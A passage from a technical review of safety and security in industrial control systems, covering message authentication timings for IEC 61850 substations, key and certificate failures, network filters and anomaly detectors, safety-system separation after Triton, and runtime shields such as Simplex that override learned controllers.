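The 2020 edition of the standard recommends two MACs in place of signatures: HMAC with SHA-256, and AES-GMAC, which is based on the AES cipher (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*, 2026).

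### Streams of measurements

Trip messages are urgent but rare. Substations also carry sampled values, continuous streams of current and voltage readings that relays use to detect faults. The sender has to finish each frame before the next is due, often within a fraction of a millisecond.

In August 2026 Hussain and colleagues published tests of authentication for all eight standard stream profiles. They used two Raspberry Pi computers, one to publish the stream and one to receive it, and timed each MAC 100,000 times. On a 120-byte input, HMAC averaged 9.8 microseconds and AES-GMAC averaged 4.9. Chaskey-12, a lighter MAC that the 2020 edition does not recommend, took about 0.5 microseconds after the researchers optimised the program. Their scheme also saves time by calculating the MAC only over the fields that change from frame to frame. The receiver compares the other fields with stored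 copies.

The total publishing delay runs from the moment the readings are available until the finished frame reaches the network port. With Chaskey-12, the results were:

| Samples per second | Samples per frame | Time between frames | Publishing delay | Fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 250 µs | 71.93 µs | Yes |
| 4,800 | 1 | 208 µs | 71.93 µs | Yes |
| 4,800 | 2 | 416.7 µs | 84.27 µs | Yes |
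| 5,760 | 1 | 173.6 µs | 71.93 µs | Yes |
| 12,800 | 8 | 625 µs | 151.79 µs | Yes |
| 14,400 | 6 | 416.7 µs | 126.01 µs | Yes |
| 15,360 | 8 | 520.8 µs | 151.79 µs | Yes |
| 96,000 | 1 | 10.4 µs | 71.93 µs | No |

In the one-sample profiles, calculating the MAC accounts for less than 1 per cent of the delay. Most of the rest comes from building the frame and passing it to the network port. The 96,000-sample profile would therefore almost certainly fail on this hardware even without authentication. Replacing Chaskey-12 with HMAC would raise the delay to about 81 microseconds, which is still short enough for the other one-sample profiles.

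The receiver may have less time to spare because it often handles several streams. A relay that receives ten streams of 4,800 frames a second has to check 48,000 tags a second. At 9.8 microseconds per tag, HMAC would occupy 47 per cent of one processor core.

The MAC timings are averages and do not establish a worst case. If ten of the 100,000 runs had taken a millisecond each, the average would have risen by only 0.1 microseconds. At 4,000 frames a second, a delay that rare would still occur every 2.5 seconds on average and hold up four frames. Hussain and colleagues also ran the test at high priority on a real-time operating system, with the program locked in memory, which makes long delays less likely than on a device that is also running other tasks.

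### What a shared key gives up

Any device that can check a MAC can also create one, whereas only one device can produce a given signature. All the devices in a substation group share one key, so an intruder who takes over any of them can send a valid trip command in the name of any other. *Analysis of Message Authentication Solutions for IEC 61850 in Substation Automation Systems* (Tefek, Esiner and colleagues, 2022) lists other losses from the change of standard: simple key distribution, verification by outsiders, and proof of who sent a message. Fuloria and colleagues regard that proof as unnecessary inside a substation, where one company owns all the equipment. It could still help investigators identify the device an intruder had used.

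A separate key for each pair of devices would prevent this kind of impersonation, but the sender would have to calculate a separate tag for every receiver. A GOOSE message can have hundreds of receivers, but at 4 microseconds per tag, a sender with 250 microseconds between frames could calculate tags for at most 62, even if it did nothing else.

*Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (Tefek, Esiner et al., 2023) proposes doing most of the computation in advance. A protection message often reports only whether a breaker is open or whether a fault has occurred, so the sender can list the likely messages beforehand. It hashes each one together with a secret random number, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. It sends this value to the receivers with a message authentication code. When the event happens, the sender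 transmits the real message, its random number and the few intermediate hashes that a receiver needs to recompute that value.

To stop receivers from forging messages, the sender calculates the MAC with a key that it reveals only later, when the key can no longer be used for forgery, so the devices' clocks must roughly agree. On a BeagleBoard-X15, a small single-board computer, preparing for 32 possible messages took 210 to 250 microseconds. Checking the real message took only microseconds, compared with about 2,500 microseconds for an elliptic-curve signature. The method does not help when something happens that none of the prepared messages covers.

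Slow checks also make a receiver easier to overload, because it has to check each forged message before rejecting it. At 2,500 microseconds per check, 400 forgeries a second would fully occupy one processor core. An HMAC check took 4 microseconds on the same board, so the attacker would need 250,000 forgeries a second, more than a 100-megabit Ethernet link can carry. Whichever MAC is used, a flood could still block the network itself.

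### When a key or certificate fails

To get the group key in the scheme Hussain and colleagues describe, each device first proves its identity to a key server, usually with a certificate (a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device). The server then sends it the key. IEC (2023), in its catalogue entry for the key-management standard IEC 62351-9, says that long-term keys are most often certificates with their private keys, and that shared keys are for group sessions. So although the 2020 change took slow public-key calculations out of the 3-millisecond path, the devices still depend on certificates.

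If a relay's certificate expires, the relay can keep using its current group key, and nothing appears wrong. When the group changes to a new key, the key server refuses to give it to the relay. The other devices then discard the relay's messages because the tags do not match. If the key server fails shortly before a key change, every device in the group may have the same problem at once.

The effect of a key failure depends on what the receiver does when valid messages stop. A safety link with a watchdog goes to its safe state, so the failure causes a spurious trip. A breaker that waits for a GOOSE command stays closed, so the failure can cause a missed trip. If the breaker's controller raises an alarm when it stops receiving the relay's regular status messages as valid, the alarm should reveal the fault before anyone needs the breaker.

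The effect of a key failure on safety depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a key failure disables a safety function once in ten years. If staff restore it within 8 hours, the function is unavailable for 8 / 87,600 = 0.00009 of the time, about a tenth of the maximum for SIL 3. If nobody notices for a month, the figure is 0.008, which is most of the maximum for SIL 2. The usual calculation for a safety function counts only equipment failures, so it would leave out this downtime.

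In the later paper *Key Management for Substations*, Fuloria and Anderson describe how a hardware fault in the database that holds a substation's keys might cause the substation's devices to stop accepting commands from the station controller. Backups would reduce this risk, but each copy of the keys gives an attacker another target. From experience with prepaid electricity meters in the 1990s, they expect the full cost of a reliable system to be several times the first estimate.

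They also warn against simply revoking the certificate of a device that may be compromised, because this would cut off equipment that the substation needs for safety. The device may have to keep running until the utility can repair or replace it. Fuloria and colleagues also argue that utilities should not be burdened with replacing certificates in tens of thousands of devices every two years. They propose that an engineer install a key once, when setting up the device. This removes the expiry date, but a stolen key then stays useful until somebody notices the theft.

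### Signing without encrypting

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US agencies and departments, applies "zero trust" to industrial control, which means that a device does not trust a message merely because it comes from inside the network. The guide prioritizes authentication and integrity over confidentiality, and warns that encryption can add delay and complexity to safety-critical systems.

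It also describes digital signatures as generally safer than full encryption because "expired certificates will not halt operations if communications remain in the clear". This is true only if engineers configure the receiver to act on messages that fail the signature check. If the receiver discards them, an expired certificate stops a signed message just as it stops an encrypted one. When messages are unencrypted, engineers can have the receiver raise an alarm and keep acting on them for a limited time, but it would also accept forged messages during that time.

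For the fastest messages, engineers have to take "signing" to include MACs, because the measurements rule out most signatures. Delay is a weaker argument against encryption than the guide implies. Fuloria and colleagues considered that AES encryption added almost no delay for messages this short, once the keys are in place. Gstür, Ramadan and Hagenmeyer (*Quantum-Resistant Crypto-Agile Inline Authentication and Encryption Framework for IEC 61850 Digital Substations*, June 2026) reported that their add-on device could authenticate and encrypt substation messages and still deliver them in under 3 milliseconds. The better reason to leave urgent messages unencrypted is that a receiver without the right key cannot read an encrypted message.

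The guide requires encryption for data that enters or leaves the control network, especially over telephone lines and other outside networks. Inside the network, it advises protecting addresses and function codes first, because they reveal what a command is for. An intruder can learn less from routine readings, which change constantly.

### Is authentication worth it in a closed substation?

Fuloria and Anderson doubt that cryptography is worth having inside a fenced substation whose network is closed to outsiders. They argue that an intruder who gets into the building, or a dishonest technician, can reprogram devices through their maintenance ports. Malicious software inside a device can send commands with valid authentication tags because the device holds the key. In each case, staff must inspect and reload the equipment, and if it uses cryptography, they must also replace the keys. Fuloria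 and Anderson expect utilities to adopt authentication in substations mainly to satisfy regulators.

ABB, which makes substation equipment, funded the first author's research and employed two of the paper's four authors. This is some reason for caution, since manufacturers would bear part of the cost. But the argument does not depend on who funded it, and it is especially strong for a group key, because an intruder can take the key from any one device.

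Fuloria and colleagues gave much of the reply in their earlier paper. They expected a capable state to break through firewalls using unknown software flaws. They also expected utilities to misconfigure some firewalls, and staff to create connections that are then forgotten, such as a radio link that lets a technician work from a truck. CISA's guide similarly concludes that defences at the edge of the network are no longer enough.

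The disagreement is about whether an attacker can reach the network without controlling a device that holds the key. Tefek and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who enters through a compromised remote connection or an infected computer and can send any message, but cannot change the software in the relays. A MAC stops this attacker from forging a trip, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over a relay. The case for authentication is therefore stronger in a substation with remote access and many networked computers than in a closed one. Utilities can make the group key harder to steal by keeping it off office and maintenance computers. Fuloria and Anderson themselves see more value in authentication for equipment outside the substation fence, such as devices on poles.

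Old equipment is now a greater obstacle to authentication than delay. Presekal, Rajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Brownfield Digital Substation Cyber Security with HMAC Authentication*, found few compatible commercial devices for existing substations. They used inexpensive Raspberry Pi computers to add HMAC to commercial relays and met the time requirements in a laboratory simulation. The device from Gstür and colleagues can let selected messages through unprotected, so a utility can convert a substation in stages. Each stream that bypasses the check remains open to forgery until the conversion is complete.

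### From substations to plant links

The substation timings allow a rough estimate of the delay that authentication would add to the compressor's safety link. Each exchange has two messages, and each message needs one MAC calculation at each end. On the Raspberry Pi 2, the four calculations take about 0.2 milliseconds together. The worst-case response time grows by twice the added delay, so it would rise from 140 to about 140.4 milliseconds, still below the limit of 150.

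With RSA signatures on the same board, signing the two messages would take 20 to 24 milliseconds. The worst-case response would rise to between 180 and 188 milliseconds, making the safety function too slow. The pressure vessel could use either method, since 48 milliseconds is about 0.5 per cent of its 10 seconds. Both results use average timings, so a real design would need a margin for slower runs.

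Many plant protocols already have secure versions, such as CIP Security and Modbus over TLS, the encryption protocol that also protects websites. CISA said in February 2026 that secure versions of industrial protocols had existed for more than two decades without wide adoption, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. According to the April guide, owners often leave them disabled to make equipment easier to connect or to keep it compatible with older devices.

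TLS is fast once a connection is running, because it then uses shared keys, but setting up the connection takes longer. In the version that Fuloria and Anderson describe, each end performs a private-key operation and the two exchange several messages. On the Raspberry Pi 2, the private-key operations alone would take at least 20 milliseconds. If the compressor's connection dropped, its 40-millisecond watchdog could easily run out before the connection was working again. Testing only established connections would miss this delay.

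Where a device cannot run a secure protocol, CISA advises owners to put a gateway in front of it to handle authentication and encryption. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this leaves traffic between the gateway and the device unprotected. An intruder on that short stretch can still forge commands. The gateway can also fail, which would stop genuine commands from reaching the device.

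## Filters, access rules and separation around safety systems

A gateway that authenticates messages for an old device is an inline filter, which means that messages must pass through it and it can drop them. The firewalls between parts of a plant network are also inline filters. Every filter delays messages, but most add so little delay that even the compressor can tolerate it. The greater danger is that a filter drops a message that a safety function needs.

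### How a filter decides

The simplest filters use address rules, which compare a message's sender, receiver and type of traffic with a list. For systems where an attack could have a moderate or high impact, NIST's 2023 security guide for industrial control selects "deny by default", which means the filter drops anything the list does not allow. This suits plants because their traffic changes little, but it can also block a legitimate message that nobody thought to list. Suppose engineers build the list by recording a month of normal traffic, and one safety controller sends a command to another only in an emergency. The list will not include that command, and the filter will block it the first time the plant needs it.

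Address rules cannot distinguish a harmless command from a dangerous one if both come from the same computer. Some filters therefore inspect the command itself, and can let an operator's computer read a trip point but not change it. Such a filter has to understand the protocol and see the commands, which encryption hides from it as well as from intruders. Jamal and Daniels point out in *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation* that some plant protocols are proprietary or encrypted, which makes inspection harder.

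Inspection also does little against an intruder who has taken over a computer allowed to send the command. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) notes that commands from a compromised operator station still look legitimate to detectors outside the control loop.

Other filters check the order of messages. GOOSE messages, which substations use for urgent commands, carry two counters. The status number goes up with each new event, and the sequence number counts repeats of the same message. A relay might send 4-0, 4-1 and 4-2, and then 5-0 when a fault occurs. If another 4-0 arrives after that, it is probably an old recording, and the filter drops it. Repeats should also arrive at known intervals, so the filter can detect messages that arrive too often or stop arriving. Unlike an address rule, these checks require the filter to keep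 a record of earlier messages.

A learned anomaly detector replaces written rules with a model trained on recorded traffic. It flags messages that do not fit the pattern of that traffic.

### Three checks against four attacks

*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) compares a MAC check, a rule-based filter and a combination of the two. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the University of Michigan-Dearborn, used a laboratory substation at Virginia Tech, with a real-time simulator in place of the power system. The network included two commercial protection relays and a program that carried out the attacks. The checks ran on an ordinary computer that simulated another relay.

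The MAC check used AES-GMAC tags, and the rule-based filter used the two counters and the arrival times, without cryptography. The combination checked the MAC first and applied the rules only to messages that passed.

| Attack | What the attacker does | MAC check | Rule-based filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Resends a recorded trip message | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Masquerade | Forges a new event with the right counter values | Stopped | Missed | Stopped |
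| Flooding | Sends 1,000 false messages a second | Stopped | Failed, and genuine messages were lost | Stopped |
| Message dropping | Makes a switch discard genuine messages | Missed | Detected but not stopped | Detected but not stopped |

The MAC check accepted the replayed message because its tag was genuine, and the rule-based filter accepted the masquerade message because its counters were correct. Using the two together stopped both attacks. This supports the 2020 edition of the substation security standard, which specifies checking the counters as well as the MAC.

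Flooding got past the rule-based filter and also made it drop genuine messages. At first the filter dropped the false messages because they broke the rules, but eventually it lost track of the counters. A filter of this kind compares each message with earlier ones, so if a false message corrupts its record, the next genuine message can look out of order. A breaker behind the filter could then fail to receive a real trip command, and the attacker would have used a security measure to disable a safety function.

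The combination avoided this because the MAC check removed the false messages before they reached the rules. If the rules had come first, the flood would probably have disrupted them in the same way.

None of the three could recover messages that the switch had discarded. The rules detected the loss from the gap in the counters and the unusually long silence. The MAC check alone raised no alarm, because every message that arrived was genuine. Herath and colleagues suggest sending messages along two separate network paths, or having the network reroute traffic when the filter detects a loss.

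The researchers also measured how long each check took:

| Check | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| MAC check | 0.38 ms | 0.64 ms |
| Rule-based filter | 0.25 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Both | 0.54 ms | 0.88 ms |

According to earlier work that the paper cites, generating the tag adds less than 1 millisecond of delay. The total delay is therefore under 2 milliseconds, within the 3 milliseconds available for a trip message. An address rule requires less computation than the rule-based filter, so it should be faster on the same computer.

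The combination would also fit the compressor's safety link. Each exchange has two messages, so checking them would add at most about 1.8 milliseconds to the round trip. Generating the tags would add less than 2 milliseconds more, and the compressor can tolerate just under 5 milliseconds.

These times are probably longer than a well-designed relay would need. On small single-board computers, calculating an HMAC tag took only 0.02 to 0.05 milliseconds, so most of the 0.38 milliseconds here probably comes from the software around the calculation. But the maximum times are only the longest observed, so the worst case could be longer. For safety, the average delay matters less than how often the rules would drop genuine messages during a real grid fault, when many devices send bursts at once. The attack results are only pass or fail and don't include that rate.

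### Learned detectors

Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, tested five learned models on simulated substation traffic in which about 7 per cent of the messages belonged to attacks. One was a random forest, a set of decision trees, which learned from labelled examples of attacks. The other four were autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal traffic and flag messages they reconstruct badly as suspicious. The plain autoencoder examines one message at a time, while the GRU, LSTM and RNN versions examine several consecutive messages together.

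Moore reports precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks detected). The error rates in the table follow from these figures:

| Model | Delay | Attacks missed | Genuine traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.8 ms | 4% | 0.4% |
| LSTM | 1.9 ms | 13% | 0.9% |
| RNN | 1.2 ms | 20% | 0.4% |
| GRU | 1.1 ms | 15% | 0.7% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.04 ms | 16% | 8% |

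Moore considers the GRU model the best suited to inline use. However, an error rate of 0.7 per cent would mean about 600 false alarms a day for a relay that sends one message a second. Relays repeat their GOOSE messages, so losing one at random usually does little harm. But the errors may not be random. If a model flags a message because the event behind it is rare, it may flag the repeats too.

*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) warns that an automatic blocking system could mistake a rare grid disturbance for an attack and block the response to the disturbance. The paper therefore recommends automatic blocking only for traffic that is not critical to safety, such as connections for remote maintenance.

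Moore measured these delays on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so they may not apply to a substation, where a relay would probably be slower. However, some of the random forest's delay comes from the software library Moore used.

Accuracy carried over even less well when Moore ran the models, without retraining, on data from another test bed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.95 to 0.14 for the random forest and from 0.87 to 0.20 for the GRU. Part of the drop may have occurred because the second data set lacked some measurements, which Moore replaced with zeros. Adjusting the alarm thresholds to local traffic would probably help. Even so, good results in one substation are weak evidence that a model will work in another.

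A plant can avoid wrongly blocking messages by giving the detector only a copy of the traffic. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) describes a one-hour test on two electricity meters with average round-trip times of 5.5 and 6.3 milliseconds. Monitoring changed these averages by at most 0.11 milliseconds. However, a forged command has already reached its target by the time the alarm sounds.

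*SoK* (2023), a review of research on industrial intrusion detection, warns that blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack. NIST similarly suggests that plants set malware protection to notify staff rather than quarantine files.

### When the filter itself fails

A filter can also crash or lose power. If it then blocks all messages, it fails closed. If it lets them all through, it fails open. As with a key failure, the effect on safety depends on the receiver:

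| Receiver | Filter fails closed | Filter fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker that waits for a trip command | The breaker misses a real command | A forged command can open the breaker |
| Safety link with a watchdog | The plant shuts down without need | Forged readings can prevent a real trip |

Neither failing open nor failing closed is always safe, and NIST leaves the choice to the plant. Physical equipment has the same problem. Closing a valve often makes a process safe, but NIST notes that valves that fail closed may interfere with cooling.

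At the two highest of its four security levels, IEC 62443 requires that the filters at a control system's boundary be able to fail closed without disrupting the SIS or other safety functions. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to design the system so that no safety messages need to cross the boundary. CISA's zero-trust guide similarly recommends that each zone of the network be able to sustain its critical functions without the others.

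If a safety message must cross a filter, failing open is much less dangerous when the receiver checks message authentication codes (MACs) itself, because it still rejects forgeries. If a gateway fails open in front of an old device that can't check MACs, the device accepts any command that reaches it.

Staff are also likely to notice when a filter fails closed, because regular traffic stops, but a filter that fails open may show no symptoms. Suppose a filter fails open once in ten years on average, and staff test it once a year. By the λT/2 formula used for safety functions, the network is unprotected 5 per cent of the time (0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05), or about 18 days a year. Monthly tests would cut this to about a day and a half a year.

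The formula assumes that failures are random, but an attacker may be able to overload the filter deliberately. The attacker then gets in if the filter fails open, or cuts off safety messages if it fails closed.

Some designs replace a bad command instead of dropping it. In *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024), the control system executes a fail-safe command whenever a request breaks the agreed protocol. The paper acknowledges that some systems may have no such command, and that the method assumes doing nothing is always safe. This assumption can fail for equipment that a controller switches on and off at precise intervals. Suppose a controller runs a heater at 20 per cent of full power by turning it on for one second in every five. If the controller stops sending commands while the heater is on, the heater stays at full power. A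 shield that overrules a learned controller has the same problem, because it needs a replacement command that is safe at that moment.

### Access rules in an emergency

Access rules can delay people much as filters delay messages. In the pressure vessel example, the operator's response to an alarm is a layer of protection that fails one time in ten. Suppose a locked account stops the operator from acting on 2 per cent of the alarms that would otherwise get a response. The layer's probability of failure rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, so the expected frequency of a burst rises by 18 per cent. The SIS and the relief valve need no login, so the lockout does not affect them.

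Many computer systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. This stops an intruder from guessing passwords, but an operator under stress can get locked out by mistake, and an attacker can lock operators out on purpose. NIST recommends these locks only for accounts and computers that the plant does not need for continuous operation, such as administrator accounts and engineering workstations. For operators, the plant can record failed attempts and alert security staff instead.

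NIST also lets plants relax automatic screen locks where an emergency requires an immediate response. Staff can put the display in a room with controlled access, which partly replaces the password. IEC 62443 likewise requires that authentication not hinder emergency actions.

CISA recommends multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for privileged remote access and for software changes to critical controllers. These tasks can usually wait a minute, unlike an emergency shutdown.

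CISA's guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" for urgent cases that the normal rules would obstruct. Its suggestions include written procedures and "break-glass" accounts, which give staff access when the usual route is too slow or does not work. These accounts should have a limited lifespan, and the plant should audit their use closely. If a device cannot support emergency accounts, NIST accepts manual procedures.

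Anyone who steals an emergency account's password can also use it to get around the access rules. A short lifespan limits this risk, but the account may have expired by the time an operator needs it. An account that depends on a central login server can also fail if the emergency includes a network outage. Plants therefore need to test these accounts regularly, including with the network disconnected.

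No set of rules covers every case. Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), a column by Ian Verhappen, argues that every organisation needs a default for unforeseen conflicts, especially in the middle of the night. The organisation could put safety first and rely on network zones to contain an intrusion. It could put security first and rely on the safety system for protection, which would probably cause an outage. Or it could leave the decision to the operator. Verhappen chooses safety first. Putting security first works only if the intruder has not reached the safety system.

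### Triton and the separate safety system

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached a safety instrumented system (SIS), but the attack ended in a harmless shutdown. Jamal and Daniels, who work for two Saudi oil and petrochemical companies, describe Triton as the first publicly known malware designed to target an SIS. They argue that the attackers exploited a lack of clear standards for dividing plant networks.

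The shutdown is weak evidence that a SIS under attack will always stop the plant. An intruder who controls a SIS might instead leave the plant running with its protection disabled. CISA's guide therefore suggests that operators may need to shut down a plant if they detect a compromise on its safety network, accepting a financial loss to avoid injuries.

After Triton, vendors and government agencies published advice on separating the SIS from other systems. Some called for an isolated network, while others asked only for a firewall between the control and safety systems and the business network. Jamal and Daniels warn that plants may misjudge whether they comply because "isolation" has no agreed definition. They compare four arrangements:

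| Arrangement | Link between SIS and BPCS | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | None | A compromised BPCS does not affect the SIS | Staff need separate screens and portable drives |
| Interfaced | Direct links between individual controllers, with limited data | Operators see the main SIS alarms and readings on their usual screens | More engineering work, and full diagnostics only at the SIS |
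| Integrated, restricted | Shared system with access limits | Full information in one place, at lower cost | More routes for attack, and the firewalls may be compromised |
| Integrated, open | Shared system without limits | Simple to manage | Hard to protect, with major consequences if an attack succeeds |

The case for integration is partly about money and partly about safety. An operator who has to watch two sets of screens may react more slowly to an alarm, and a combined record of events makes it easier to find out why a trip happened. Staff may also neglect the security of an isolated system because they believe nobody can reach it, even though they still have to move updates and records in and out, often on USB drives that can carry malware.

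Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, argue for strict separation, with the SIS having its own power supply, cables, sensors and actuators, logic and memory. On a shared processor, a fault in ordinary control software could lock up the computer or overwrite memory that the safety software needs. They accept that firewalls and partitions reduce this risk but note that neither is perfect. They also argue that commercial pressure for "faster, better, cheaper" systems pushes plants towards integration.

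The pressure vessel's control fails dangerously once in ten years, and with independent layers a burst is expected once in a million years. Suppose one in twenty of the control failures comes from a shared power supply or processor and disables the SIS too. Only the operator and the relief valve then remain, so these failures alone cause 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000005 bursts a year. With the other control failures included, a burst is about six times as likely as it was with independent layers.

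This is a stronger argument for separation than Triton, because it applies to ordinary faults as well as attacks. Most benefits of integration only require data to leave the SIS. A data diode, which CISA lists among the tools for dividing networks, is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. With one installed, operators could see SIS alarms and readings on their usual screens, but an intruder in the BPCS could not send anything back through the diode. It would also block legitimate requests to reset or bypass a safety function, so staff would have to make them at the SIS itself.

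## How a monitor or shield overrides a learned controller

A shield has to replace any command it rejects. "Safety filter" is a general name for such components. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that detects danger, a fallback policy that supplies safe commands, and a mechanism that determines when and how to use them.

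The table compares four common designs. Each of them reads the measured state of the plant and the command that the learned controller proposes.

| Design | What engineers supply | Check at each step | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | A fallback controller and the states it can recover from | Will the plant still be in one of those states after the command? | The fallback controller takes over |
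| Synthesised shield | A written rule and a simplified model with finitely many states | Can the rule still be kept, whatever the plant does next? | The shield picks a permitted command |
| Barrier filter | A measure of the distance to the limit, and a model | Does the command use up too much of that distance? | The filter makes the smallest sufficient correction |
| Predictive filter | A model and a region known to be safe | Does a safe plan exist that starts with this command? | The filter uses the nearest command that has one, or its last plan |

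### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Sha and colleagues introduced the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have proved safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a small rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 4 metres if v is 4 metres per second and a is 2 metres per second squared. The fallback controller can prevent a collision only if it takes over while every obstacle is further away than this braking distance. The states that meet this condition form its recoverable region.

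A decision module switches to the fallback controller when the proposed command would take the system out of the recoverable region within one time step. Suppose the pressure vessel's fallback controller closes an inlet valve, which takes 3 seconds. The pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per second, so it could rise by 0.6 bar before the valve is shut. The fallback controller therefore has to take over by 9.4 bar to keep the pressure below the trip point of 10 bar. If the decision module checks every half-second, the pressure can rise another 0.1 bar between checks, so the module should switch at 9.3 bar.

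A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can intervene too late. It would allow full inflow at 9.9 bar, and the pressure would reach the trip point just as the fallback controller began to close the valve. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that looking further ahead does not always solve the problem, because the last chance to avoid an unsafe state may come before that state falls within the period the check covers. In the paper's simulations of vehicles and aircraft, methods that looked ahead for unsafe states sometimes violated the safety distance.

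Simplex's guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the fallback controller is proven to work throughout the recoverable region, the limit on how far the plant can move in one step is correct, and the measurements are accurate. Simplex is cautious, so it would overrule a learned controller that might have let the vessel's pressure rise to 9.5 bar and then brought it down again unaided. Miller and colleagues trained the switch itself by reinforcement learning. Their switch kept the required distance in all their reported scenarios and often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50 per cent. However, a trained switch is another learned component that needs to be verified.

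In the original design, the fallback controller stays in charge once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues return control if a simulation finds that the learned controller would not trigger another switch within a set period, or if the plant is well inside the boundary. Control of the vessel might switch to the fallback controller at 9.3 bar and back only below 9 bar. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth every half-second.

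Researchers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes it the last layer of protection around systems that use large general-purpose models.

### Checking the fallback while the system runs

Proving a fallback controller safe in advance is difficult for complicated equipment. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check at every step:

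1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller, which may itself be faulty, adds further commands to make a sequence.
3. The decision module predicts what the sequence would do. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it and sends the first command. Otherwise, it sends the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

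Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with one safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module could ensure safety by rejecting every proposal, so they also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the other two components perform ideally.

Miller and colleagues list this design as safe only if the fallback controller can recover from every safe state. That condition is needed when the check covers only a limited period. It is not needed for the design as Mehmood and colleagues define it, because the last command must be safe to repeat forever.

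The first of two case studies simulated robots that started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by stopping their calculations early. In a test with seven robots, the fallback controller proposed paths that crossed, and the decision module used the stored sequence instead. With twelve robots, the module rejected the proposed commands ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

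The second case study simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. The researchers tested these networks alone and with the decision module, which enforced a separation of 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
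|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case was safe even with the networks alone, but they pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the margin was half a foot, which was possible only because the decision module could predict the simulated flights almost exactly. A plant would need a wider margin. The experiment is good evidence that the method can combine two unreliable controllers safely, but it does not show how well the method would cope with an inaccurate model.

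### Shields built from a written rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. With G for "always" and X for "at the next second", part of the rule is:

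G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

This means that whenever an open valve closes, it stays closed for two more seconds. The engineers also supply a simplified model of the tank, in which the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre a second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open.

A program combines the rule and the model into a game. One player picks the valve commands, and the other picks any inflow and outflow that the model allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The program finds every state from which the first player can obey the rule forever, and the shield permits only commands that are certain to lead to one of these states.

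The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres could flow out. These limits are not in the written rule but follow from the rule and the model together.

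A shield of this kind can give the learned controller a list of safe commands to choose from, or correct unsafe commands after the controller chooses them. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that in both cases the rule always holds and the shield forbids a command only if it might lead to a violation. The proof applies only if the equipment behaves in ways the model covers. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could overfill the tank.

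In the tank experiment, computing the shield took less than a second. Programs trained with and without the shield ended up controlling the tank equally well, but the shielded ones learned much faster. In a driving test, the unshielded program was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

Newer shields can allow commands that carry a small risk, instead of blocking every command that could lead to a violation. The shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the probability that each command will lead to a violation, and blocks commands whose probability is above a chosen threshold. In a small grid world with lava, thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 both led to only a few violations, whereas an unshielded program kept making them throughout training, even though it learned the task reasonably well.

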